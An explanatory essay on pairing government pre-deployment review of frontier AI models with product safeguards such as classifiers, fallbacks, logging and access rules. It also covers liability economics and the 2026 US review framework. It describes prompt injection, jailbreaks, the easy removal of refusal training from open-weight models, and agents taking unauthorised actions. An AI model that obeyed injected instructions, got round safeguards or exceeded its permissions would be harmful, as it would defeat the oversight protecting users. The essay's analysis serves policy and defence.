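# Combining government pre-deployment review with product-level safeguards for AI systems

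## The model, the product and the two layers of oversight

Government pre-deployment review means that a government, or a body acting for one, examines an AI model before the developer releases it. Product-level safeguards are the filters, access rules and other measures that companies build into or around a model to prevent harmful use or behaviour once it is in use. In the United States and Britain, the reviews rest on voluntary agreements with developers, while companies create the safeguards themselves. Different people run the two layers, at different times and on different objects, so a good result from one is weak evidence about the other.

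Both layers matter most for frontier models. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. This threshold rises as models improve, so a model that qualified in 2023 would fall far short now.

The model is the trained network, in practice a very large file of numbers (its weights, or parameters) that turns text into more text. The product is what people use, and it combines the model with written instructions, tools it can operate, filters on its traffic and rules about who may use it. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released one set of weights in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went to everybody, with extra safeguards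 that block work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Mythos 5 scores far ahead of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on tests of skills such as writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Fable 5 does about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because its safeguards pass such requests to that older model. Someone testing Mythos 5 and someone testing Fable 5 would therefore accurately report very different levels of danger from identical weights.

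### One request, start to finish

Suppose an administrator at a small hospital asks Fable 5.2, the newest Fable model, to work out why a server keeps failing, and attaches a file of error messages.

Classifiers examine the request before any answer appears. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, in this case roughly "allow" and "block". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the company's safety classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when somebody asks for a safeguarded task or when the model produces a harmful output. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they run on every user request and cover everything the model reads: memory, files, web search results and material from connected services. A line in the administrator's error file could therefore trigger a classifier even if nobody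 at the hospital had ever read it.

If a classifier fires, the app runs the request again on a less capable model. Offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, and biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5. The user sees a notice and a label showing which model answered. Switching models is one kind of fallback, which is what a product does instead when a safeguard triggers. Other products might refuse, call in a person or stop safely. For a few kinds of request, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, Anthropic provides no fallback model and the product blocks them.

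If no check flags the request, the model starts to answer. Developers also train models to decline harmful requests, so the model itself provides another safeguard. Checks continue while it writes, and a classifier can stop an answer midway.

To diagnose the server, the model may need tools, such as web search, file access and perhaps the ability to run commands. The model reads each result as new text, so attackers can plant instructions in a web page or document and hope that the model follows them, a technique known as prompt injection. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, developers made progress against prompt injection in 2025, but in tests at that time sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

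The last safeguard is logging. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days for models of this class. With a record of past requests, investigators can look for patterns across many conversations that a check on a single message can easily miss, such as one person splitting a dangerous job into harmless-looking pieces.

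Blocked requests are handled differently if the hospital uses a help-desk tool that a software firm built on Fable through Anthropic's API, which lets one program call another. Automatic fallback is off by default in the API. Until the firm configures one, a blocked request returns a stated reason for stopping and, as Anthropic notes, a status code of 200, which normally means success. A tool that checks only for error codes could therefore miss the block and show the administrator an empty reply.

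### Errors and attacks

A classifier can wrongly flag a harmless case (a false positive), as it would have if it had stopped the administrator's innocent question, or wrongly let a harmful case through (a false negative). Reducing one kind of error with the same classifier generally increases the other, and Anthropic chose to accept more false positives. It calls the Fable blocks "intentionally broad", tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity, and advises against using the models for professional biology research for now. According to the Anthropic system card, the company put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and left precision for later.

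Anthropic's price list gives a rough idea of which categories have more false positives. Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output if they were blocked for biology, frontier model development or distillation (copying a model by training another on its outputs). These categories have its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. It does not charge for requests blocked at that stage in other categories, including cybersecurity.

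Some false negatives happen by chance, but people also cause them deliberately. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block, and a universal jailbreak works across a class of harmful tasks. In red-teaming, people or programs also try to make a system fail, but they do it so that its owner can fix it.

Published assessments of AI safeguards differ considerably. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that staff at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. Their tests produced instructions for chemical and biological weapons. A few weeks later, Anthropic judged that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Both statements can be true, because the British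 finding covers many models and many kinds of harm, while Anthropic was describing one set of safeguards on one product. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, although it drew on outside testers, including UK AISI.

Developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and post-release monitoring so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. The *International AI Safety Report* update calls this strategy defence-in-depth. It adds less protection when the same attack can defeat several safeguards at once.

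### Where the government reviewer looks

A government reviewer usually sees the model before any of this traffic exists, and often without most of the protections just described. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers frequently supply it with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. When a model refuses a request, the tester learns little about what it could have done. Anthropic also ran most of its own human-led biological weapons tests of Mythos 5 on a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes the model refuse.

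A model's ability without safeguards also matters because safeguards can be removed. Anthropic concedes in the system card that a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. The filters on Anthropic's servers would not apply to a stolen copy.

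Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without the filters, and without having to steal the model. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 edition of the international report, notes that misuse of these models is especially hard to prevent and trace. Government testers can download them too. CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, but a bad result can't stop people from getting a model that is already public.

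In practice, the two layers overlap. UK AISI tested both the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's June models and the robustness of their safeguards, and CAISI's agreements allow assessment both before and after release. Products also keep changing after the reviewers have finished. Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier on its own apps and platform on 6 August 2026, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. Until the update reached those services, how strictly Fable screened a biology question depended on where the customer had bought access.

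### How the agreements came about

American testing began under the Biden administration, whose 2023 executive order led to the US AI Safety Institute. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to major new models before and after public release, with feedback to the companies in collaboration with the British institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would turn the institute into CAISI, which NIST (2025) described as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. Testing expanded after that, though many had expected less of it. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Axios' *U.S. ramps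 up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements continued on updated terms. A month later Executive Order 14409, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, called for a further voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking ability. That same month the government also used export controls, which are not voluntary, to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 until 1 July.

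### Who does what

CAISI negotiates the voluntary agreements and leads the unclassified evaluations, which focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements also allow testing in classified settings. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses the centre's new name, though the older one is still more familiar. The change fits an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

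The centre is small for the job. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to one of its offices. The story also says that the centre has stopped publishing its research. That seems to apply mainly to its reports on particular AI systems, which people outside government need to learn what a review found. NIST still lists new guidance from the centre, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

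The US National Security Agency has a narrower role. Under the June order, its director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models".

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and pre-deployment access to leading models. It says it had tested more than 30 of them by December 2025. It publishes research and works with Britain's national security agencies.

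The European Union relies on law. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce serious risks. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing from February 2026, gave 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission's enforcement powers would begin.

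China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, focuses first on the service that the public will use. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services that could sway public opinion. Prohibited content is a central concern. Chinese research institutes also work on frontier risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a risk management framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2026.

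Developers still do most of the testing and safeguard work. Anthropic ran most of its June evaluations in-house, and it made the launch decision itself, using evidence that included outside testers' findings. Developers also build the classifiers and decide how strict to make them. Companies that build on another developer's model choose the instructions, tools and users, and those using an API may also have to arrange the fallback.

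The hospital's help-desk tool is the last step in this chain. A government may have examined the model, and Anthropic tested its own safeguards, but the software firm built the model and safeguards into a new product that neither the government nor Anthropic has necessarily seen. Which of these checks should the hospital, the firm or a government rely on, for which harms, and how far?

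## Deciding which risks to check before release and which to catch in use

The hospital, the software firm and the government can only decide one risk at a time what to check before release and what to catch in use, because a check that works well for one harm may miss another entirely. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety. Upstream safety concerns the model apart from any particular application, for example whether it will explain how to make a bomb. Downstream safety concerns a system in its place of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. Government reviewers work mostly upstream, and product safeguards work downstream. Most risks have both upstream and downstream elements, so the three must decide which layer should provide the main check and what the other should add.

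### Five questions to ask about each risk

It helps to state the risk narrowly first. "Cyber misuse" is too broad to assign to anyone, whereas "somebody with little training uses the public app to break into a company" names a user, a product and a harm. Then ask:

1. Does the harm follow from raw capability or from context? If a skill is dangerous almost wherever it turns up, a laboratory test can measure it. If the same output helps one person and harms another, only somebody who can see the setting can tell the two apart.
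2. Can testers see it before use? Some failures show up in an afternoon. Others appear only across thousands of conversations, or in conditions that nobody thought to test.
3. Who holds the needed knowledge? Governments have classified information about what weapons programmes and hostile hackers are still missing. Companies have usage logs.
4. Can anyone undo the harm? A company that can restore a deleted file from a backup can afford to learn from its first few mistakes. Nobody can recall an epidemic.
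5. Can the person who wants the harm remove the safeguard? Motive matters here. A criminal running a downloaded model will strip out its filters, while a hospital running the same model has every reason to keep them.

These answers should not count equally. The last one should be considered first, because a safeguard that the likely attacker can remove deserves no credit against that attacker, however well it scored in testing. A harm that is irreversible and follows from capability needs a check before release, while a bad result can still delay or change the launch. A harm that depends on context should be handled mainly in the product. If it is also irreversible, the company should test the finished product before launch, since a reviewer who sees only the model can't. Where the answers conflict, it often works to measure the capability before release and use the result to decide how strict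 the filter should be.

| Risk | Capability or context? | Visible before use? | Who knows most? | Reversible? | Can a wrongdoer remove the safeguard? | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Mostly capability | Partly | Governments | No | Yes, with open or stolen weights | Before release, with strict filters behind it |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Capability, though defenders need it too | Largely | Governments on threats, developers on use | Partly: a patch stops new break-ins but does not recover stolen data | Yes, with open or stolen weights | Before release, then filters and access rules |
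| An agent taking unauthorised actions | Both | Partly | The company running the agent | Depends on its permissions | Usually no wrongdoer involved | In use: permissions, human approval, logs |
| Bad advice to a person in crisis | Mostly context | Partly | The product company and clinicians | Sometimes not | Usually no wrongdoer involved | In use, after a test of the whole product |
| Errors on unusual inputs in a medical or driving system | Context | Never completely | The manufacturer and the operator | Often not | Usually no wrongdoer involved | In use, after a test of the whole product |
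| Fabricated images | Mostly context | Partly | Product companies and the platforms where images spread | Rarely, once people have copied them | Yes, with open weights | In use; both layers for sexual images of children |

Several of these cells are judgement calls. For agents (models that act through tools), testers can use a simulation before release to measure how often the model oversteps. But the damage depends on what the agent can reach. A mistake by the hospital's help-desk tool wastes an hour of somebody's time if the tool can only read error logs, but is far worse if it can also delete patient records. The software firm sets those permissions, so it is responsible for the main check.

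Bad advice in a crisis is the hardest row to assign to one stage. It can lead to a death, which is a reason to check early, but whether a reply is dangerous may depend on who is asking and what they said earlier. Government testing of the model alone would therefore add little. The company could have clinicians test the finished product before launch, then monitor how it behaves with real users. The medical and driving row works similarly, except that the pre-launch test has to cover the specific clinic or roads where people will use the system.

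### Is safety a property of the model?

The table's first question sorts most of the risks, and it is also the most disputed. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, questions about the safety of a model alone are not meaningful.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks somebody into opening a malicious link. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model never receives. To make the model refuse all phishing emails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails. They see the same pattern in disinformation, where an adversary can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. They cite research finding that true but misleading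 posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times more than false ones did. On biological weapons, they argue that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result, and that most of the questions along the way are ordinary biology.

They conclude that the main defences against misuse should sit outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners, for example, catch phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it. Closed models also have an advantage, they say, because their developers keep the weights private and can search their logs for misuse.

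In a reply titled *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) argues that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) lean towards Narayanan and Kapoor's view in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, but they distinguish a system built to do harm, which they liken to a weapon, from a general tool like a hammer.

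A general-purpose model can also become dangerous in almost any setting, even if no one designed it as a weapon. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to load a web page. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor could cite work, some of it their own, which found that open models added little risk in the automated detection of software flaws, but that judgement is now out of date. Nothing about the setting makes the ability to build such attacks harmless in general, and a tester can measure that ability before release.

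But the reply doesn't refute the original argument, because they concern different decisions. A reviewer can judge whether a model can build exploits without any context, but deciding whether to block a particular request requires context, since a security team testing its own servers may type exactly what an attacker would. Anthropic's advice that professional biologists avoid Fable for now comes close to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that a developer who wanted certainty would have to refuse all help with bioengineering.

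Narayanan and Kapoor are right about most of the table's agent, medical and driving rows, and about how to filter in all six rows. Their argument is weakest on software flaws and, probably, biological weapons, where measuring the capability early is very useful even if no filter can cleanly separate harmful requests from legitimate ones. Their argument applies only partly to crisis advice. They exclude overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice from it and accept that studying models makes sense there, so testing the model for plainly wrong answers is still useful.

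They first listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception to their rule, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model has no way to determine who consented. Sexual images of children remain an exception because nobody needs context to judge them. They still thought a blanket refusal to generate nudes was a reasonable tradeoff for many developers, because it inconveniences honest users much less than a refusal to write emails would.

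Their essay is also more favorable to government review than its title suggests. They say people can always misuse a model, so testers should stop asking whether they can and instead give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They think outsiders should lead this work, because a developer that builds the best possible hacking test may have to admit that it has released a hacking tool.

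### Checking beforehand or paying afterwards

Economists have long studied a similar choice. A government can set safety rules that apply before an accident (*ex ante*), or it can let victims sue for compensation afterward (*ex post*) and rely on the threat of lawsuits to make companies careful. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a working paper published in 1984, the legal economist Shavell (1983) named four factors for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

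A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expresses most of this mathematically. A company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *h*. The socially optimal level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*, so the company should keep spending until another dollar of care prevents only a dollar of expected harm. If the company faces only lawsuits, victims sue with probability *q*, and its assets are worth *y*, it instead minimises *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*. Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm, the company has $1 billion and the chance of a lawsuit is one half. The company will then take only as much care as a $500 million accident would justify, which is a twentieth of the actual harm.

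Regulation has the opposite weakness. In Shavell's model, the regulator knows how harm varies across companies but can't tell how risky any particular company is, so it sets one standard for all of them based on the average risk. Safer companies then spend too much on safety and riskier ones spend too little.

Using both can therefore beat using either. Every company meets the standard, and those with the most to lose in court go beyond it. The regulator can even set a lower standard than it would on its own, because liability makes up some of the difference. The result depends on how badly *q* and *y* weaken the threat of a lawsuit:

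- If companies expect to pay in full for any harm, liability alone is best.
- If the threat is weaker but still moves the riskier companies, the two are complements.
- If it is so weak that nobody does more than the standard requires, regulation alone does just as well as both.

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987; journal version 1990) gives a reason to combine regulation with liability even when companies can pay and victims always sue. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if a court decides that it took too little care, and it has to guess beforehand how much care the court will require. Taking more care makes accidents less costly and also improves the company's chance of being cleared. Companies therefore take too much care when the legal standard is nearly certain, because a little extra almost guarantees that they will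 be cleared, and too little when the standard is very uncertain, because extra care barely changes the odds. A minimum safety rule raises care in both cases, so it helps only when companies would otherwise take too little, and the best minimum is usually below the ideal level of care. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) treated these results as conjectures and completed the argument.

AI products fit the uncertain case for now. Kolstad and colleagues' example of that case was genetic engineering, then a new technology, which they contrasted with car accidents, for which courts had plenty of precedent. The United States already combines the two methods for medicines. Manufacturers must test a drug before the regulator licenses it, and patients can still sue afterwards. The same combination suits the medical row of the table. It also suits crisis advice, where there is an identifiable victim and usually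 a record of the conversation.

No developer could pay for an epidemic, and investigators might never trace one to a chatbot, so protection against biological weapons depends almost entirely on checks before release. Even for smaller harms, a small software firm may not have enough money to cover the damage its help-desk tool could do, so a hospital using the tool would be unwise to rely on suing the firm.

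Frontier AI differs from Shavell's model in two ways. His regulator can't inspect companies one by one, but only a few developers build frontier models, so a government can test each model and learn roughly how dangerous it is. It could never test each of the thousands of products built on those models, which is a good reason to leave the products mainly to the companies and the courts. Shavell's regulator can also stop a company from operating until it meets the safety standard. A voluntary review can't, so it does more to inform people about risks than to make developers take precautions.

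Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that when courts make mistakes, the risk of being sued discourages useful innovation, so meeting a standard set in advance should sometimes reduce penalties or rule out lawsuits. For AI, any such protection ought to cover only what the reviewer examined, because passing a test for weapons knowledge doesn't show how a product built on the model will treat a suicidal teenager.

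### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are harder to manage through either pre-deployment review or product-level safeguards. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), UK AISI says that developers who publish a model's weights permanently give up the ability to monitor its use, update its safeguards, control who has access and withdraw it. Refusal training stays in the downloaded model, but users can often reverse it easily.

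Some developers release models with weak safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested its successor in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In simulated tests, simple attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on the protected Claude models they tried. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, though SaferAI's result for GLM-5.2 also suggests weak safeguards.

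Product safeguards can still help on open models. In the rows with no wrongdoer, the company running the product wants them to work. However, François and colleagues note that most closed models reach customers with some filters built in, while firms building on open models must find or make their own.

The last effective check against deliberate misuse of an open model comes before its developer publishes it, but national reviews reach only some developers. China's Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and CAISI did not publish its assessment until 17 September. Coverage is also incomplete within the United States. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House completed its voluntary review framework on 1 August and previewed it to selected companies, leaving out most smaller and open-source developers. Mozilla's *The state of open source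 AI* (2026) says that Washington "debated a ban and declined it". A ban would have done little about copies already on people's computers.

The time open models take to match closed ones therefore matters a great deal. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general estimate, counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The gap grows daily until a better open model appears. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Companies may also have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer.

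Open-weight models seem to be further behind in hacking than in overall capability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that the research group Epoch AI put the hacking gap at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. In May, Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months in overall capability. UK AISI's July estimate for hacking was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so a difference of a month or two between their estimates means little.

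UK AISI has since found, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the gap has broadly held. Kimi matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, though neither finished the hardest. So from November, an attacker blocked by Fable 5's cyber filter could download a model with roughly the skill that the filter was withholding. The filter had delayed such attackers by about five months, and a government should not count on it for longer, though it may still stop people who lack the hardware or patience to run their own copy.

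Reviews of closed models can therefore also serve as forecasts. If testers find a dangerous new skill in a closed model in June, defenders can expect it in a free model without safeguards around the end of the year. They can use that time to find and fix software flaws. Selected defenders used early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. The fixes also have to reach users. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 worked from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered. Biology has no equivalent of a software update, so a few months' warning helps much less there, and the decision to publish a model's weights matters more.

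## Setting up a government review: which models, what access, what powers

A government can review AI models before release only after someone has settled which models the review covers, who judges them, what the reviewer receives and for how long, what the public learns, and whether the reviewer can delay a release, attach conditions to it or block it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, publicly answers about half of these questions. Most of the other answers are in a document that the administration refuses to release.

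Under the order's third section, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. These partners get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. General release comes later, but the order sets no date for it. Every step is optional for the developer. Trump had called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after technology executives objected to an earlier draft. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the signed text as narrower. The review window reportedly shrank from 90 days to 30.

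### Which models, and who judges them

The easiest way to decide which models to cover is to set a threshold for the number of computing operations used in training, as the European Union and California do. A developer knows the figure in advance, and nobody has to test the model. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same level of skill with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models unless regulators keep lowering it.

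Under the American order, national security agencies measure a model's skill directly. They develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that passes a threshold is covered. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to score just below the threshold, and it keeps hostile governments from learning which skills worry American officials most. But it also leaves developers unsure whether their models will be covered. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), companies wanted to know early whether the models they were developing were likely to fall under the framework. The government will share the threshold with them only "as appropriate".

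A capability threshold is also slightly circular, because the government has to test an unreleased model to find out whether the review covers it. It can test only what the developer chooses to hand over. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

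The criteria look narrow. The order's benchmark covers only hacking, although a check before release matters most for biological weapons, which CAISI tests for under separate agreements. The framework that the administration finished in August narrows the criteria further. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed on White House meetings, it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The second term may be broad enough to include biological risks, but outsiders can't tell.

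Leaving out open-weight models has a practical justification. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the policy consultant Joseph Hoefer told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), referring to two families of Chinese models. A Chinese company has little reason to seek the goodwill of the US government. But American companies also publish open models and might well have cooperated, so excluding open models gives up pre-release checks where they could help most.

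The order gives the deciding role to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. The NSA knows what hostile hackers can already do, and a reviewer needs that knowledge to judge what a new model would add. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it may want early access to a model that is good at hacking, whatever the safety test finds. According to the Congressional Research Service, a memorandum Trump issued three days after signing the order directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

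A civilian testing body such as CAISI has less of a conflict and can speak more freely, but it is small and knows less about threats. In practice the administration seems to have divided the work, since Axios' sources said that various officials would take part in each review and no single office would run it. This brings in more expertise but makes it harder for a developer, or Congress, to find out who decided what.

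### What the reviewer receives, and for how long

Testers can have different levels of access. With an ordinary account, they see what a customer sees. With a version whose safeguards are off, they can measure what the model is able to do. If they hold the weights, they can run any experiment, including classified ones, without the developer watching, but the weights can then be stolen from the tester as well as from the developer.

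The order provides only for "access", subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Under the framework Axios' sources described, the models stay in high-security environments during the review, few employees can use them, and detailed logs record who does. These precautions are sensible because, as the Congressional Research Service warns, federal systems full of sensitive model details and cyber-threat data could become a target. The Service also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about how they designed and trained a model and what their own red-teaming found. The answers could be as useful as access to the model, because a reviewer with a few weeks can't repeat months of the developer's testing.

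At the August meetings, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. A late version is the one people will use, and an early one may behave quite differently. However, by that stage the developer has a launch date and customers waiting, so acting on a bad result is harder. Reviewers would avoid much of this problem by testing for dangerous skills early and then briefly checking the nearly finished model, though this would require two reviews.

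The order gives reviewers at most 30 days. They may finish sooner, but they have no right to more time, even if they need it. A short limit protects developers from indefinite delay, but it makes slow tests harder to do well, such as testing whether a model helps novices in a laboratory.

The period also ends when the trusted partners get the model, which news reports often confuse with public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may then have the model to themselves. This early-access stage may protect people more than the review does. Defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of software flaws, and an extra month for repairs is useful because open models are about half a year behind closed ones in hacking. The order also tells agencies to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including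 covered frontier models where appropriate. The small hospital with the failing server might therefore qualify for early access, but it can't check because the government has published no criteria for trusted partners.

### What the public learns

A government can publish a review's rules, its results, or both. There is a good argument for withholding some detailed results, because they can help attackers. That argument is much weaker for rules about who takes part and what they agree to.

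On 3 August the White House said it had completed the framework by the deadline but would not publish it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. However, an official told Axios that the White House had no duty to "broadcast" a document merely because it was unclassified. On 4 August staff went through the document with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

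The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, then sued on 1 September. It argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, without any legislation authorizing it. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents.

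The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, with an index describing each withheld document. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index. One document is the framework itself, a seven-page Word file dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record covering the framework's legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, that identify the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The government withheld every page. For the framework, it relied partly on the exemption for national security secrets, which seems to conflict with the official's remark in August about unclassified material.

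Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds in the documents it reviewed in early November. In the index, the government says it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers propose customers and officials clear them. Officials were doing this more than a month before the framework existed.

Published results are also scarce, apparently because of official instructions. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect, though CAISI's September assessment of GLM-5.3 still came out. An American hospital would have more use for a few plain sentences about the models it is likely to buy, which would not help an attacker much. They could say which version the government tested, what it tested for, which safeguards were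 on, and whether anything serious remained unfixed.

### The GPT-5.6 release

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June 2026, about five weeks before the framework was due. Two weeks earlier, the government had used export controls to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market.

OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities. On 26 June it announced a "limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" and said the government had asked for this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called it "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes both statements and cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.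 OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

Accounts differ on how much choice OpenAI had. OpenAI said only that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. PYMNTS reported that the administration pressured the company and approved the partners, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) also describes pressure and government vetting. The index from the lawsuit is more consistent with the PYMNTS and Stratfor accounts. The earliest message it lists clearing trusted partners for a covered model is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's announcement, although the index doesn't name the model.

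The GPT-5.6 episode also departed from the sequence in the executive order, under which the government examines a model before the partners get it. The partners were already using GPT-5.6 while officials decided whether the public could. So in practice the government controlled the date of public release, a decision the order does not mention.

### Is it licensing?

Under a licensing system, releasing a product without permission is illegal. The administration bases its claim that it has created no such system on clause 3(c) of the order, under which nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Developers request the review themselves, and the order sets no penalty for those that don't. An article in Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have set up mandatory licensing without a statute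 to base it on, that the order invokes none, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt to run such a scheme.

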